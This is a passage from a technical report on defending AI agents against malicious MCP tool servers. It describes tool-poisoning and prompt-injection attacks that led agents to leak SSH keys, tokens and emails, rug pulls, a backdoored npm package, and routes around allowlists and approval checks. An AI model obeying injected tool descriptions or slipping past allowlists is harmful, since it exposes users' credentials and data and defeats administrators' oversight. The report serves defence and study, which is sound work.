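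Weizman and Samet also tested Claude Code, using an instruction file they had written. In about half of the attempts, Claude Code changed a setting so that its requests went to the researchers' server, along with the user's login token. That server could then answer in place of the model and send back commands. Protecting the server list alone is therefore not enough, since an attacker who can choose where an agent gets its answers hardly needs to add a tool server. The two success rates come from different files with different aims, so they don't show that one agent is safer than the other.

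### Which checks each kind of list needs

| How the product gets its list | Who can add a server | Checks before a server starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the code | Anyone who can change the code | Code review and a pinned version |
| Edited by users | Anyone who can reach the settings or the backend behind them | Login and role checks on the backend, and a sandbox or no local servers at all if the product is hosted |
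| Loaded from a project folder | Whoever wrote the project | A person's approval of each server, tied to its full definition |
| Writable by the agent | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Settings that the agent can't change, or an approval that it can't give |

A server list fixed in code needs the fewest checks, because adding a server means changing the program, and many teams already review code changes. But the list is fixed only if the code contains every part of each entry, so a list that takes a server's address from a form, the model or, as in Google's sample, an environment variable doesn't count.

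When users can edit the server list, the right checks depend on whose machine starts the server. On the user's own computer, the product can show the full command and let the user decide. A hosted product can't rely on its users' approval, so the backend has to refuse local commands or confine them. Accepting only remote servers keeps strangers' programs off the machine, but the servers' tool descriptions can still mislead the model. If colleagues share an agent, a server that one person adds can mislead the model while it works for the others. A cautious product would therefore make a new server available only to the person who added it until an administrator approves it for everyone.

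Each server in a project's list needs its own approval. Deep Agents Code, LangChain's coding agent, already asks for approval when a server is new or its definition has changed. The host should store approvals outside the project folder, because otherwise the author of a malicious project could include an approval along with the server. Imported workflows, such as Flowise's, need the same safeguards, even though they reach the product through a settings page.

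A server list that the agent can edit is the hardest to protect, because a coding agent usually runs under the user's account and can change any file the user can. Making the settings file read-only does little if the agent can make it writable again. The operating system or a sandbox has to stop the agent from changing either the list or the record of approvals, and has to apply the same limits to every program the agent starts, including another copy of itself.

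## Servers that change after approval, and registries that do not vet them

An entry in a server list can stay the same while the server behind it changes. In the scheduling assistant, the calendar server's entry is a web address and the web reader's entry is a package name. The calendar company can rewrite its software, reword its tool descriptions or add tools at the same address, and the web reader's author can publish a new version under the same name. Neither change alters the developer's list, so a check that runs only when the list changes will not run.

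Someone who approves a server is approving it as it was that day. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a study of threats to MCP, attributes this to the protocol, which has no way to pin the version of a tool description or identify it by its content. A server that passed an audit may therefore behave differently later. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull".

### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

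Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for prompt injection in a tool's description, and demonstrated the attack on Cursor. The researchers wrote a tool called `add`, which added two numbers but also took a third parameter, `sidenote`. Its description contained instructions to read the user's MCP settings file and private SSH key (a file used to log in to other computers), pass their contents as `sidenote`, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic.

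Cursor's agent followed the instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full arguments, so the user saw a request to add two numbers while the key went to the server.

In another Invariant Labs experiment, the attack worked without the agent calling the malicious tool. The researchers connected a trusted email server alongside the malicious one and rewrote the description of `add`, claiming that all emails had to go to a particular address to prevent technical problems. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it called the trusted server's tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. A user checking which servers the agent had called would have seen only the trusted one.

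Both attacks would work equally well if the server's description had been harmless when the user approved it. Showing users the full description at installation is good practice, but it does not protect them if the description is changed later.

### How often models obey a poisoned description

MCPTox, an early benchmark for tool poisoning, used 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that more capable models were often easier to exploit in this benchmark. One plausible reason is that they follow instructions better, including the attacker's.

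Later results are more mixed. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attacks and 12 ways of running an agent, most of them open-source frameworks. They gave each agent an ordinary task, a legitimate server, a malicious server and a folder with a planted secret. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs, but the rate varied widely by model, from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 12.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 followed the malicious instructions about twice as often as Mistral Large 2. Capability alone doesn't explain these differences, and Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause is how much work each company put into training its models to resist.

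The planted secret reached the attacker's test server in only 12% of the successful attacks. This understates the danger, because in about half of the successes the agent called a dummy tool that recorded the request without forwarding anything. The very low success rates may also make models look safer than they are, because the attacks used published techniques. Similar attacks may have appeared in the models' training data, and a new one might succeed more often. Some of the known attacks were much more effective than others, and instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time.

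Recognising the attack also did not always stop a model from carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of those it identified the injection in its output and then followed the injected instructions.

None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for instructions or compared a server's tool list with the previous one. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the twelve set-ups. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, largely because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block attacks that copied a legitimate tool's name. A developer who relies on a model's resistance to attacks therefore has neither check as a backup after switching to a cheaper model.

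Shaikh and Montaruli reported these problems to the maintainers, who rejected all five reports. LangChain replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. But in a rug pull, the developer had good reason to trust the server at first. The maintainers of the MCP SDK wrote that hosts should guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, and should not rely on a notification from the server, since the attacker controls it. They are right about the notification, since a malicious server can change without sending one. But reviewing calls does not always help either, as a theft of emails in September 2025 showed.

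### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. It had written an MCP server and made the code public on GitHub, but had not published it in the npm package catalogue. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, a developer copied Postmark's code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`, the name Postmark used on GitHub. Postmark confirms that it was not involved with the package.

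The copy worked as described for its first 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the author controlled. Koi's package-monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour, and its researchers found the line. They contacted the author, who deleted the package from npm without replying. Existing installations kept running.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
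|---|---|
| 15 September | The author publishes the first version |
| 17 September | Version 1.0.16 adds the hidden copy |
| 25 September | Koi publishes its findings, and the package is gone from npm |

These dates come from The Hacker News (2025), Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The package was clean for about two days, so it is a poor example of the real risk Koi describes, that a tool can be legitimate for months and become essential to a team's work before it turns malicious.

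The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and The Hacker News reports 1,643 in total, which is compatible because the package existed for less than two weeks. Koi assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, counted each as one organisation, and estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. Koi calls this estimate a guess, and it sells a product that blocks such packages. The theft itself is not in doubt, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open database of malicious packages, also records that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16.

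The code that Snyk published shows why other checks would have missed the blind copy. The email tool accepts a recipient, a subject and a text, and has no parameter for blind copies. The server added the extra address after it received the call, so a person who carefully reviewed every argument would have approved an ordinary email. The result returned to the model named only the intended recipient.

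Limiting the server's credentials would not have prevented the theft, because the server needed permission to send email and used that permission to steal it. A sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark would also have failed, because Postmark's own service delivered the copies. The malicious release reported its version to hosts as 1.0.0, so a host relying on that number could not have recognised it.

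A developer who checked Postmark's documentation would have found no link to the package, and might not have installed it. A developer who had already installed it could have stayed on an earlier version until somebody had reviewed the changes. Snyk found only one notable difference between the last clean version and the latest malicious one, so the review would have been short.

### Tools that arrive after approval

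An honest operator can also change what an agent can do by improving its product. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, counted more than 90 tools on GitHub's official server. Some, such as `get_pull_requests`, only read data, while others delete files or logs. Few developers would have considered each tool before connecting. The count is about a year old, so the number may have changed.

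Errico and colleagues say that almost all hosts automatically enable new tools when a server adds them. All three work for security or compliance companies and cite no survey to support "almost all", but the claim fits the SDKs and frameworks covered earlier, most of which accept every tool unless the developer sets a filter. Shaikh and Montaruli found that the frameworks they studied fetch the tool list at most once per session. An agent built on one of these would therefore get the new tool the next time it starts. This delays the change but gives no one a chance to refuse it.

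Developers often give a server a broad token because one of its existing tools needs it, and any tool the operator adds later can use the same token.

Approving tools by name keeps new ones from running. Errico and colleagues say that when an agent tries to use a new tool, the call should fail with a clear message that the tool is unavailable, the user should learn that it needs review, and an administrator should look at its description before allowing it. The message matters because an agent that gets an unexplained error may try another way to reach the same result, and a user who sees one may switch off the filter.

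### What the official MCP Registry checks

Most developers can't inspect every server and update, so it would help if the catalogue they install from did it for them. The official MCP Registry, in preview since September 2025, only lists servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it stores each server's name, the package or web address where hosts can find it, and instructions for starting it, but no server code.

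The Registry verifies who may use a name. A publisher who logs in with the GitHub account `alice` can use only names that begin with `io.github.alice/`, according to Model Context Protocol. To use a name based on a domain, a publisher must prove control of that domain.

This would have made it harder to impersonate Postmark, because only the owner of Postmark's domain could have published under it. But the author of the fake package could still have listed it under their own GitHub account, with `postmark-mcp` after the slash. The Registry would have verified the account, and users would have had to notice that it wasn't Postmark's.

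The Registry leaves security scanning to package catalogues such as npm and to "downstream aggregators", the marketplaces that copy its data and present it to users. The security company Socket quotes Antanavicius, who works on the Registry, as saying that the team was postponing source code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning until after the first version.

The Registry removes malware when its maintainers learn of it, and Model Context Protocol (2025) invites users to report malicious servers. But under its moderation policy, the Registry does not remove servers with security vulnerabilities. According to Model Context Protocol, the Registry normally marks a removed server's entry as deleted and leaves the data readable, and marketplaces may then remove the server from their own listings. A marketplace that copies an entry once and never checks it again could keep offering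 a server that the Registry has removed.

There is a reasonable case for this division of work, because an open catalogue of names is useful and its maintainers would struggle to audit every program on it. The Registry's documentation advises host applications to use a marketplace instead of connecting to the Registry directly. But this division protects users only if the package catalogues and marketplaces check the programs, and there is evidence that both can fail. The malicious version of `postmark-mcp` had been out for eight days when Koi published its warning, and the package's author, not the catalogue, deleted it.

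### The marketplace test

In a test by OX Security, nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a harmless imitation of a malicious server. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, names LobeHub, a popular directory, as one of the nine.

The test suggests that a stranger could get a server listed without anyone closely examining what it did. It does not prove that the nine registries would accept any malware, because a harmless program gives a scanner less to detect, and some of them might have caught a known virus. But malicious code written for the purpose, like the one-line change in `postmark-mcp`, would not look like a known virus either.

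OX Security advises installing servers only from verified sources, such as GitHub's registry. This should reduce the risk of installing a look-alike server. But people can easily take "official" to mean "inspected", and Errico and colleagues warn that a listing in the official MCP Registry may give users a false sense of security.

Even a marketplace that examined every submission could have approved `postmark-mcp`, because the first version was clean. It would also have had to examine each update before any user received it. A marketplace can do this for packages, which have numbered versions, but for a remote server it has only an address and cannot tell when the operator changes the software.

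### What pinning and fingerprints catch

A developer can pin a local server by adding a version to its start command, for example `postmark-mcp@1.0.15`. npm does not let publishers replace the contents of a published version, so this command could never have fetched the malicious update. Without a version number, `npx` fetches the newest release whenever the machine has no copy yet, which happens on every job if each one runs on a new cloud machine. The Registry supports pinning in a similar way. According to Model Context Protocol, a publisher must submit a new version to change the data for a published one.

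Pinning one package does not pin everything it runs. The `postmark-mcp` package depended on five others and accepted a range of versions for each, so a new installation of the same release could include newer versions of any of them. Developers can prevent this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, but a bare `npx` command doesn't use one. A pinned server can also download instructions or code while it runs.

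Pinning a version also stops security fixes from arriving automatically. The agent builder Flowise needed several releases to repair its handling of local servers, and anyone who had pinned the release with the first repair would have missed the later ones. Someone still has to review each update, though pinning gives the developer time for this.

Fingerprints work on the tool list instead of the code, so they can also cover remote servers. A host computes a short code from each tool's definition when someone approves it, and computes it again whenever it fetches the list. In Python, the calculation takes a few lines:

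```python
def fingerprint(tool):
    content = json.dumps(tool.model_dump(mode="json"), sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(content.encode()).hexdigest()
```

If even one character of the definition changes, so does the fingerprint, and the host can withhold the tool from the model until someone approves the new text. A tool with no stored fingerprint is new and needs approval too. The fingerprint should cover the whole definition, as it does here, because attackers can also hide instructions in parameter descriptions and annotations. Invariant Labs recommended this kind of check in April 2025, and Shaikh and Montaruli note that it needs little computing power and no language model. The fingerprint in Deep Agents Code covers only a server's entry in the settings file, not the tools the server returns.

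A fingerprint shows that a description has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. If legitimate servers reword their descriptions every few weeks, users will see many warnings and may start to approve them unread. Showing only the words that changed would help. A fingerprint also can't detect a description that was already poisoned when the user first approved it.

Scanners are meant to fill that gap by looking for suspicious text. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that checked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly for naming another tool. The attacks it missed used other languages, invisible characters or the wording of a company policy, or put the instructions outside the description. A scanner like this is worth running because it takes almost no resources, but it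 can't replace a decision about whether to trust the server.

| Change | Pinned version | Fingerprint of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| A local package gets new code behind the same tool descriptions | Keeps the old code | Misses it |
| A local package gets a new version with a poisoned description | Keeps the old description | Catches it |
| A remote server adds a tool or rewords a description | Not available | Catches it |
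| A remote server gets new code behind the same tool descriptions | Not available | Misses it |
| A server starts to put instructions in its results | Helps only if the change needs new local code | Misses it |

`postmark-mcp` belongs in the first row. A fingerprint would not have detected the theft, because the tool's definition stayed the same when the author added the hidden copy. Snyk recommended its scanner, MCP-Scan, to people worried about the incident, though it acknowledged that the attack was a backdoor in ordinary code, not an attack on the model. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) had presented the tool as a way to detect tool poisoning and rug pulls, but a rug pull that changes only the code is much harder to find from outside.

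### Behind a remote server's unchanged interface

Suppose the calendar company starts selling its users' meetings to an advertiser. The assistant still calls `list_events`, the company still returns the right events, and the copying happens on the company's own machines. The host can inspect only the messages it exchanges with the server, and those haven't changed, so no fingerprint or scanner on the developer's side can detect the sale. Cryptographic proof of the server's identity would confirm only that the calendar company was answering.

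A remote operator could also send a clean tool list to a marketplace's scanner and a poisoned one to a chosen customer. If the customer's host had already fingerprinted the clean list, it would detect the change, which is a reason to run the check in each host as well as at the marketplace.

The developer can still limit what the operator can access by issuing tokens with narrow permissions and keeping unrelated private data away from the agent. If the company that already stores the calendar also runs the tool server, connecting to it doesn't share the calendar data with anyone new, although the assistant may still send the company other data. An independent operator is one more party that could misuse the data or have it stolen, and the developer would probably learn of either only from news reports.

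## Organisations that approve servers centrally

A developer working alone can do little to check on the calendar company, but their employer can ask how the company stores data, put conditions in a contract, and cut the server off from every agent at once if something goes wrong. Several vendors now sell tools that let organisations decide centrally which MCP servers to allow. The developer still writes the server list, but an entry is supposed to work only if someone else has approved it.

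### Three routes into a company

In May 2026, Microsoft launched Agent 365, a product for managing all the agents in an organisation. Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* lists three ways servers enter an organisation: Microsoft activates new ones in its catalogue, outside software vendors publish theirs, and internal teams build their own. None of these requires a security review by default.

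Microsoft therefore advises customers to specify in a policy who reviews new servers, such as the security team, the platform engineers or a joint board. The reviewers should check what data the server can reach, how it authenticates its callers, and whether it can keep an audit trail. They should also examine servers from some sources more closely than others.

| Where the server comes from | Checks beyond the standard ones |
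|---|---|
| Microsoft's catalogue | None named, since Microsoft has tested these servers for accuracy, latency and reliability |
| An outside vendor | An assessment of the vendor's security, data handling and contractual obligations |
| An internal team | Reviews of the code and the architecture |

Microsoft's tests of accuracy, latency and reliability don't measure security, so reviewers can't rely on them to show that a catalogue server is safe for every agent. For instance, an injected instruction could make an agent misuse the catalogue's Outlook mail server.

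### From request to approval

Suppose the scheduling assistant's developer works for a company that uses Agent 365 and wants to add the calendar server. A preview feature lets organisations register outside servers, and Microsoft describes the process:

1. The developer submits the server's address, its login method and a list of its tools.
2. The request appears in the Microsoft 365 admin center with the server's name, its publisher, the person who asked and the date. An administrator looks at the declared tools and approves or rejects the server.
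3. After approving it, the administrator also has to grant the permissions it needs in Entra, Microsoft's identity system. Until then, nobody can build an agent with it.
4. Calls to the server pass through Microsoft's gateway, and the security team can search the records to see which agent called which server and when.

The administrator can block the server later, and the block applies to calls from every supported client. Microsoft has removed the commands for approving and blocking servers from its command-line tool for developers, so administrators can now do this only in the admin center.

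The fields in a request identify the requester but don't explain why the request was approved. Microsoft's *Activate Approved MCP Servers and Manage Tool Access* tells reviewers to document their reasons, which helps when the approver has left and someone else has to decide whether the approval still makes sense.

Each agent still needs permission to use a server after the organisation has approved it. A developer can add a server from the catalogue to an agent's manifest with a single command, but according to Microsoft's *Add and manage tools*, this changes only a file in the project. A Global Administrator must grant the permission separately. The administrator could give the scheduling assistant access to the calendar server but not the mail server, so an attacker who took control of the assistant could not reach the mail server through Agent 365.

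However, the permission covers a whole server rather than an individual tool. In Microsoft's example, an agent needs `McpServers.Mail.All` to use the mail server. An administrator who grants this to an agent that only summarises mail has probably also allowed it to send mail.

The registration feature works only for remote servers with a public internet address. The assistant's other server, the web reader, is a local program, so it can't be registered. A company whose server is behind a firewall would have to make it reachable from outside before registering it, even though Microsoft presents the feature as a way to govern the internal servers that large companies already run.

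### Approvals that go out of date

Developers can't yet submit a new version of a server they have registered, so the tools it offers may later differ from those an administrator approved. Calls fail if a tool's name doesn't match the one the developer declared. This catches renamed tools, but Microsoft doesn't mention checking whether a tool's description has changed.

Some agents and connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot can now pick up new tools from a server without being republished, according to *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, itelio's copy of a notice to administrators. On 1 December 2026, Microsoft also announced that Copilot's "federated" connectors, which link it to other companies' services, can write, update and delete data. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data* advises administrators to open each connector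 and check what it may do.

Microsoft recommends reviewing approved servers regularly, particularly after updates. A company that reviews them every three months could still use an unreviewed tool for most of that time. Comparing fingerprints whenever a host fetches the tool list would catch many changes to the tools sooner.

### Allowlists inside the client

A company can also put the rule in the program that opens the connections. By default, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect it to any server. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes how an administrator can change this through managed settings, which the company installs on its machines or delivers from a central console. The strictest option is a file that fixes the whole server list. A looser one lets people add servers, provided they are on an allowlist. For the scheduling assistant's two servers,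 the allowlist could look like this:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.calendar.example/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["uvx", "web-reader@1.4.2"] }
  ]
}
```

Without the first setting, Claude Code combines the company's allowlist with any in the user's own settings, so users can add whatever servers they like. Another setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, sounds similar but locks only the rules about which calls may run. If an administrator sets that one instead, users can still extend the allowlist.

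Claude Code matches remote servers by address and local ones by their exact command, including every argument in order. Because the version number is an argument, the second entry also pins the web reader to version 1.4.2. Anthropic's sample has an `npx` command with no version number, which would still match after the package's author published a new version.

Even approving an exact command may not guarantee which program runs. Anthropic says the match covers the command and its arguments, and does not mention environment variables. The `uvx` launcher can read the address of its package catalogue from an environment variable. If Claude Code ignores these variables when matching, a user could point `uvx` at another catalogue and get a different program from the approved command.

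Administrators can also list servers by name, but Anthropic warns that this is not a security control, since users choose the names and can call any server `github`. To reduce this risk, Claude Code ignores name entries for remote servers once the allowlist contains an address, and for local servers once it contains a command. An allowlist that contains addresses and the name `github` but no commands therefore still lets any local program labelled `github` start.

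GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) introduced the same kinds of entry for GitHub Copilot in August, with the same warning about names. Copilot blocks a server if the configuration is malformed or if it can't verify the server. A company using Copilot keeps its rules in a code repository, which records who changed them, and can let individual teams define their own lists on top of the company's.

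Anthropic says the settings it delivers from its console apply to everyone in the organisation. An allowlist delivered this way has to include every server that any team needs, so the accounts department can connect to a server that only the database team asked for. Companies that install the settings with their own device management tools can give different groups different files.

### Whether the allowlist binds agents built with the SDK

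Managed settings also apply to the Claude Agent SDK. If a machine has them, the SDK loads them even when the developer has used `settingSources` to exclude all other settings files. An application built with the SDK can pass in its own settings, but according to PromptArmor's guide *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, these can only tighten the administrator's policy. A developer therefore can't switch off the allowlist with an option in the code.

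But the developer can bypass the allowlist. The SDK lets an application offer ordinary functions from inside its own process as tools, and Claude Code treats a group of these as a server of type `sdk`, which skips both the allowlist and the denylist. This makes some sense, because the functions are part of a program that is already running. However, a function called `list_events` could open its own connection to an unapproved calendar server and return the answer. The allowlist would not block that connection, because it applies only to servers that Claude Code itself connects to.

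The rules also apply only where somebody has installed them. A developer may build the assistant on a managed laptop, where the allowlist works, then deploy it in a cloud container that has no managed settings. Sessions that Anthropic hosts also don't read the policy on the developer's device. A company that wants the same rules in production has to add them to the containers it deploys and check that they are present.

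An early version of Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)* warned that settings delivered from its console were a client-side control. A user with administrator rights on a device that the employer doesn't manage could alter Claude Code. An allowlist delivered this way is better suited to employees who want to follow the rules, or who might add a bad server by accident, than to someone determined to get around it.

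### A gateway for every call

A gateway can judge each call as well as each server. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification from the company's Agent Governance Toolkit. When an agent calls a tool, the gateway works through these checks:

1. It refuses the call if the tool is on a list of denied tools.
2. If the company has listed the allowed tools, it refuses any others.
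3. If the tool is on a list of sensitive tools, it asks an approval function that the company supplies. It refuses the call if there is no such function, or if the answer is "denied" or "pending".
4. It refuses the call if the agent has used up its allowance of calls.
5. Otherwise, it forwards the call to the server.

If a check fails with an error, the gateway blocks the call. It also scans the server's response for planted instructions and leaked credentials, and by default withholds the response if it finds any. The gateway logs every decision with the time, agent, tool, arguments, outcome and reason. This log contains far more detail than an approval form, but the arguments may include private data, so the company has to protect the log as well.

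A system that refuses requests on error does not necessarily refuse them by default. In Microsoft's draft, the list of allowed tools starts out empty, and an empty list permits every tool. In Claude Code, an empty allowlist blocks every server except those the organisation provides. An administrator who manages both could easily leave the gateway's list empty in the belief that this blocks every tool.

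The draft has other weaknesses. If the gateway can't reach the public database of software vulnerabilities, it logs the error and returns an empty result, just as it would for a package with no known flaws. One part of the draft rates any change to a tool's description as critical, because it may be a rug pull, while another gives such changes the lowest of three severity levels. The allowed list contains only tool names. If the company has approved `list_events` on the calendar server, a tool with the same name on another server would also pass the check, unless the company sets up a separate policy for each server, as Microsoft recommends. Drafts are meant to expose such faults, but a buyer should test a finished gateway for them.

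### Off until an administrator turns it on

Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, keeps the MCP servers it hosts turned off until the customer's administrator enables them. Client applications can't register themselves, so an administrator has to set up each one and can restrict it to particular groups of users. Salesforce also offers a server with read-only tools, which suits an agent that answers questions about customers.

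Developers can't bypass this default in their own code, because Salesforce's servers would refuse the connection. This is the strongest control described here, but it covers only one company's servers. An employee with access to Salesforce's ordinary API could still run a third-party MCP server that fetches the same records with the employee's login. And once an enabled server has given customer records to an agent, Salesforce can't control which other servers receive them.

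### Going round the approval process

The simplest way to avoid central approval is to connect to a server directly. A developer who writes the assistant with smolagents can list any server, and neither Claude Code's allowlist nor Agent 365's approval process applies to the connection. Microsoft's runtime block applies to calls that go through its gateway. An outside server needs a public address before anyone can register it, so the developer may well be able to reach it without the gateway.

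A company can close this route by configuring its network so that agents reach outside servers only through the gateway. This is practical for agents in the company's own data centre but much harder for a laptop on a hotel network. The company can also control the credentials. As Microsoft explains, an agent gets access to a catalogue server only after an administrator has consented, so connecting directly to the mail server does not avoid the need for consent. This works for mail because the company controls access to it, but not for the web reader, which needs no credentials, or for a calendar server that a user can log in to with a personal account.

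Local servers bypass a network gateway because their tool calls never leave the machine. The web reader's requests for pages might pass through the gateway, but the name of the tool the model called and its arguments would not. Only software on the machine, such as a client with an allowlist or a device management tool, can enforce rules on local servers.

Microsoft has started to add controls of the second kind. It says the "Shadow AI" page in Agent 365 lists devices running OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, and that device policies can block it. Microsoft is extending this to Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent. These policies block the whole agent even if only one server is bad, but they work on machines that no gateway covers.

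### What central approval costs

Microsoft recommends making an explicit decision for every combination of server and agent. It also recommends limiting the number of people with administrator permissions, and approving a server requires the right to grant consent for the whole organisation. Both recommendations are sensible, but an organisation that follows them may leave a few people with many decisions to make.

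Administrators may have many servers to review. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by 17 November 2026, after its launch in May. Many of those agents may share a server or use none, so the figure does not measure how many servers administrators have approved or how long developers waited. There seem to be no public measurements of review times. Slow reviews plausibly push people towards unapproved servers, and vendors who sell tools for finding such servers have a commercial reason to think so, but nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

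Central reviewers also know less about each agent than its developer does. Microsoft tells administrators to grant permissions according to an agent's declared purpose, which the developer usually writes. If the declaration is vague, a busy administrator may approve whatever the developer asked for. Colleagues will then trust a wrongly approved server more than one a developer chose alone, because they will assume somebody has checked it.

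A change in the software that enforces the rules can affect the whole company at once. Some administrators deployed Claude Code's fixed server file and used the allowlist to block a few of the servers in it. From version 2.1.259, Claude Code no longer applies the allowlist to most servers in that file. Anthropic warns that the blocked servers will start loading without notice after the upgrade unless the administrator has put them on the denylist.

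When a new rule blocks a server that someone already uses, the server disappears from Claude Code's list without warning. The user will probably assume it is broken and look for a replacement, perhaps in a program that the company doesn't control. Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users when they introduce a rule. Before restricting anything, administrators can also have Claude Code log which servers people use, so that the first allowlist includes the ones they depend on, once someone has reviewed them.

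Companies can shorten the approval queue by reviewing fewer servers in full. Adobe's *Allow-listing trusted MCP servers* suggests allowing experimental servers in development and staging environments and only reviewed servers in production. Developers can then, for example, try five calendar servers and request approval only for the one they want. Local servers still need a sandbox in development and staging, with made-up meetings as test data and no real keys.

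## Research designs for admitting servers and checking calls

A company's allowlist usually identifies a tool server by its web address. The entry doesn't record who vouched for the server or how sensitive the data sent to it may be, and a matching address doesn't show whether the company meant to permit a particular call. In 2026, several researchers proposed stricter checks. Some run when the host connects to a server and others run on each call, so they stop different attacks.

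### A signed statement from the server's operator

Enclawed is a version of the personal assistant OpenClaw that Metere (2026) adapted for banks, hospitals and other regulated users. It was meant to use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without giving the model free use of every tool on them. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, turns the solution into a proposal that any MCP host or server could adopt. The server's operator publishes a small signed file that identifies the server and gives the level of data it may handle. For the scheduling assistant's calendar server, the file might look like this:

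```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "calendar.example",
  "publisher": "calendar-company",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "internal",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["mcp.calendar.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "calendar-company-2026",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The `clearance` is a level on an ordered scale, such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. A hospital can use a scale with levels for patient data instead. The process has five steps:

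1. The calendar company signs the file offline with a private key and publishes it at a fixed path on its website.
2. Before the first tool call, the host fetches the file and checks that it describes an MCP server and has a signature.
3. The host looks up the signing key in its own list of trusted keys. It refuses if the key is missing or has expired, if the key may not vouch for the stated level, or if the signature doesn't match the file. It also refuses if the level is too low for the data or the server's address isn't on the file's list.
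4. Whenever the model calls a tool, the host repeats these checks and looks for the tool on a list that it keeps for that server. If the tool isn't there, the host refuses before it sends anything.
5. The host records each decision in a log that links every entry to the one before, so that later tampering shows.

Only the signer holds the private key. The host keeps a list of public keys and the levels that each key's owner may vouch for. It locks this list at startup so that an injected instruction can't add a key.

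Metere leaves each organisation to decide which keys go on the list, and much of the design's value depends on that choice. If a security firm vouched for hundreds of servers, a developer could trust one key instead of judging hundreds of operators. If every operator signs only for itself, as in the example, the developer still has to judge each operator before adding its key.

Enclawed's strict version refuses any server that fails the check. Its open version warns and lets the host continue, which keeps existing set-ups working but protects only people who act on warnings.

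The design does little for local servers such as the web reader, because a local program has no website where it can publish the file. Metere also lets a server send its statement in the opening exchange of messages, but by then the host has already started the program.

### How the admission check performed

Google publishes no such file, so the case that prompted the design doesn't use an operator's signature. Enclawed instead uses its own signed extension, which names the address of Google's Gmail server and a fixed list of tools for reading and drafting mail. In a live test, the host sent an allowed call to Gmail and, without contacting the network, refused a call to a tool that wasn't on the list. This is good evidence that the tool list works with a real third-party server, but the signed statement has only worked with files that Metere generated for testing.

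Metere also had a language model attack the check. The model produced 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list and 14,378 forged statements, and the host refused them all. As Metere acknowledges, a cleverer model would have done no better, because the host accepts only exact matches for tool names and the attacking model had no trusted private key.

A smaller set of attacks was more useful because it showed that an earlier version of the host accepted a valid statement from the wrong website. Since the file is public, an attacker could have copied the calendar company's statement and published it on another site. The host now compares the server's address with the signed `netAllowedHosts` list, but the list is optional, and Metere's sample file omits it. Without the list, a host has to rely on other protections to detect a copy.

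A valid signature shows that someone with a trusted key approved the statement, not that the server behaves well. Suppose a trusted signer had vouched for the first version of `postmark-mcp`, the email package that later began copying messages to its author. The statement would have remained valid after the change because nothing ties it to the code the server runs. Metere leaves misbehaviour within the allowed tools to other safeguards, and changes in tool definitions to a separate monitor. There is also no way yet to revoke a statement, or cancel a stolen key everywhere before it expires.

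The tool list limits calls but not what the model reads, so it doesn't prevent tool poisoning.

### Eight rules for every call

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, asks what should still hold after a model has followed a malicious instruction. The answer is a set of eight "invariants", rules that software enforces whatever the model does. They rely on grants, which are records, written in advance, of who may do what to which resource:

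1. A tool's description can't create a permission.
2. A user's approval counts only if a grant already covers the call.
3. The software works out which file, calendar or address a call would really reach, and checks that instead of the name in the request.
4. A grant belongs to a particular caller. A colleague who needs the same access gets a separate grant.
5. A grant covers particular operations on particular resources, and it can expire or be revoked.
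6. When the software transfers stored data, it checks that the destination may receive that type of data.
7. Every refusal leaves a record of that attempt and the reason for it.
8. Each request must carry the right protocol information, and an approval works once, for the exact request that the user approved.

The rule about approval differs most from the SDKs covered earlier, where a user's "yes" is usually enough to let a call run. Under Liu's rules, a user who clicks through dialogs out of habit still can't approve sending meetings to a stranger's address, because no grant covers it.

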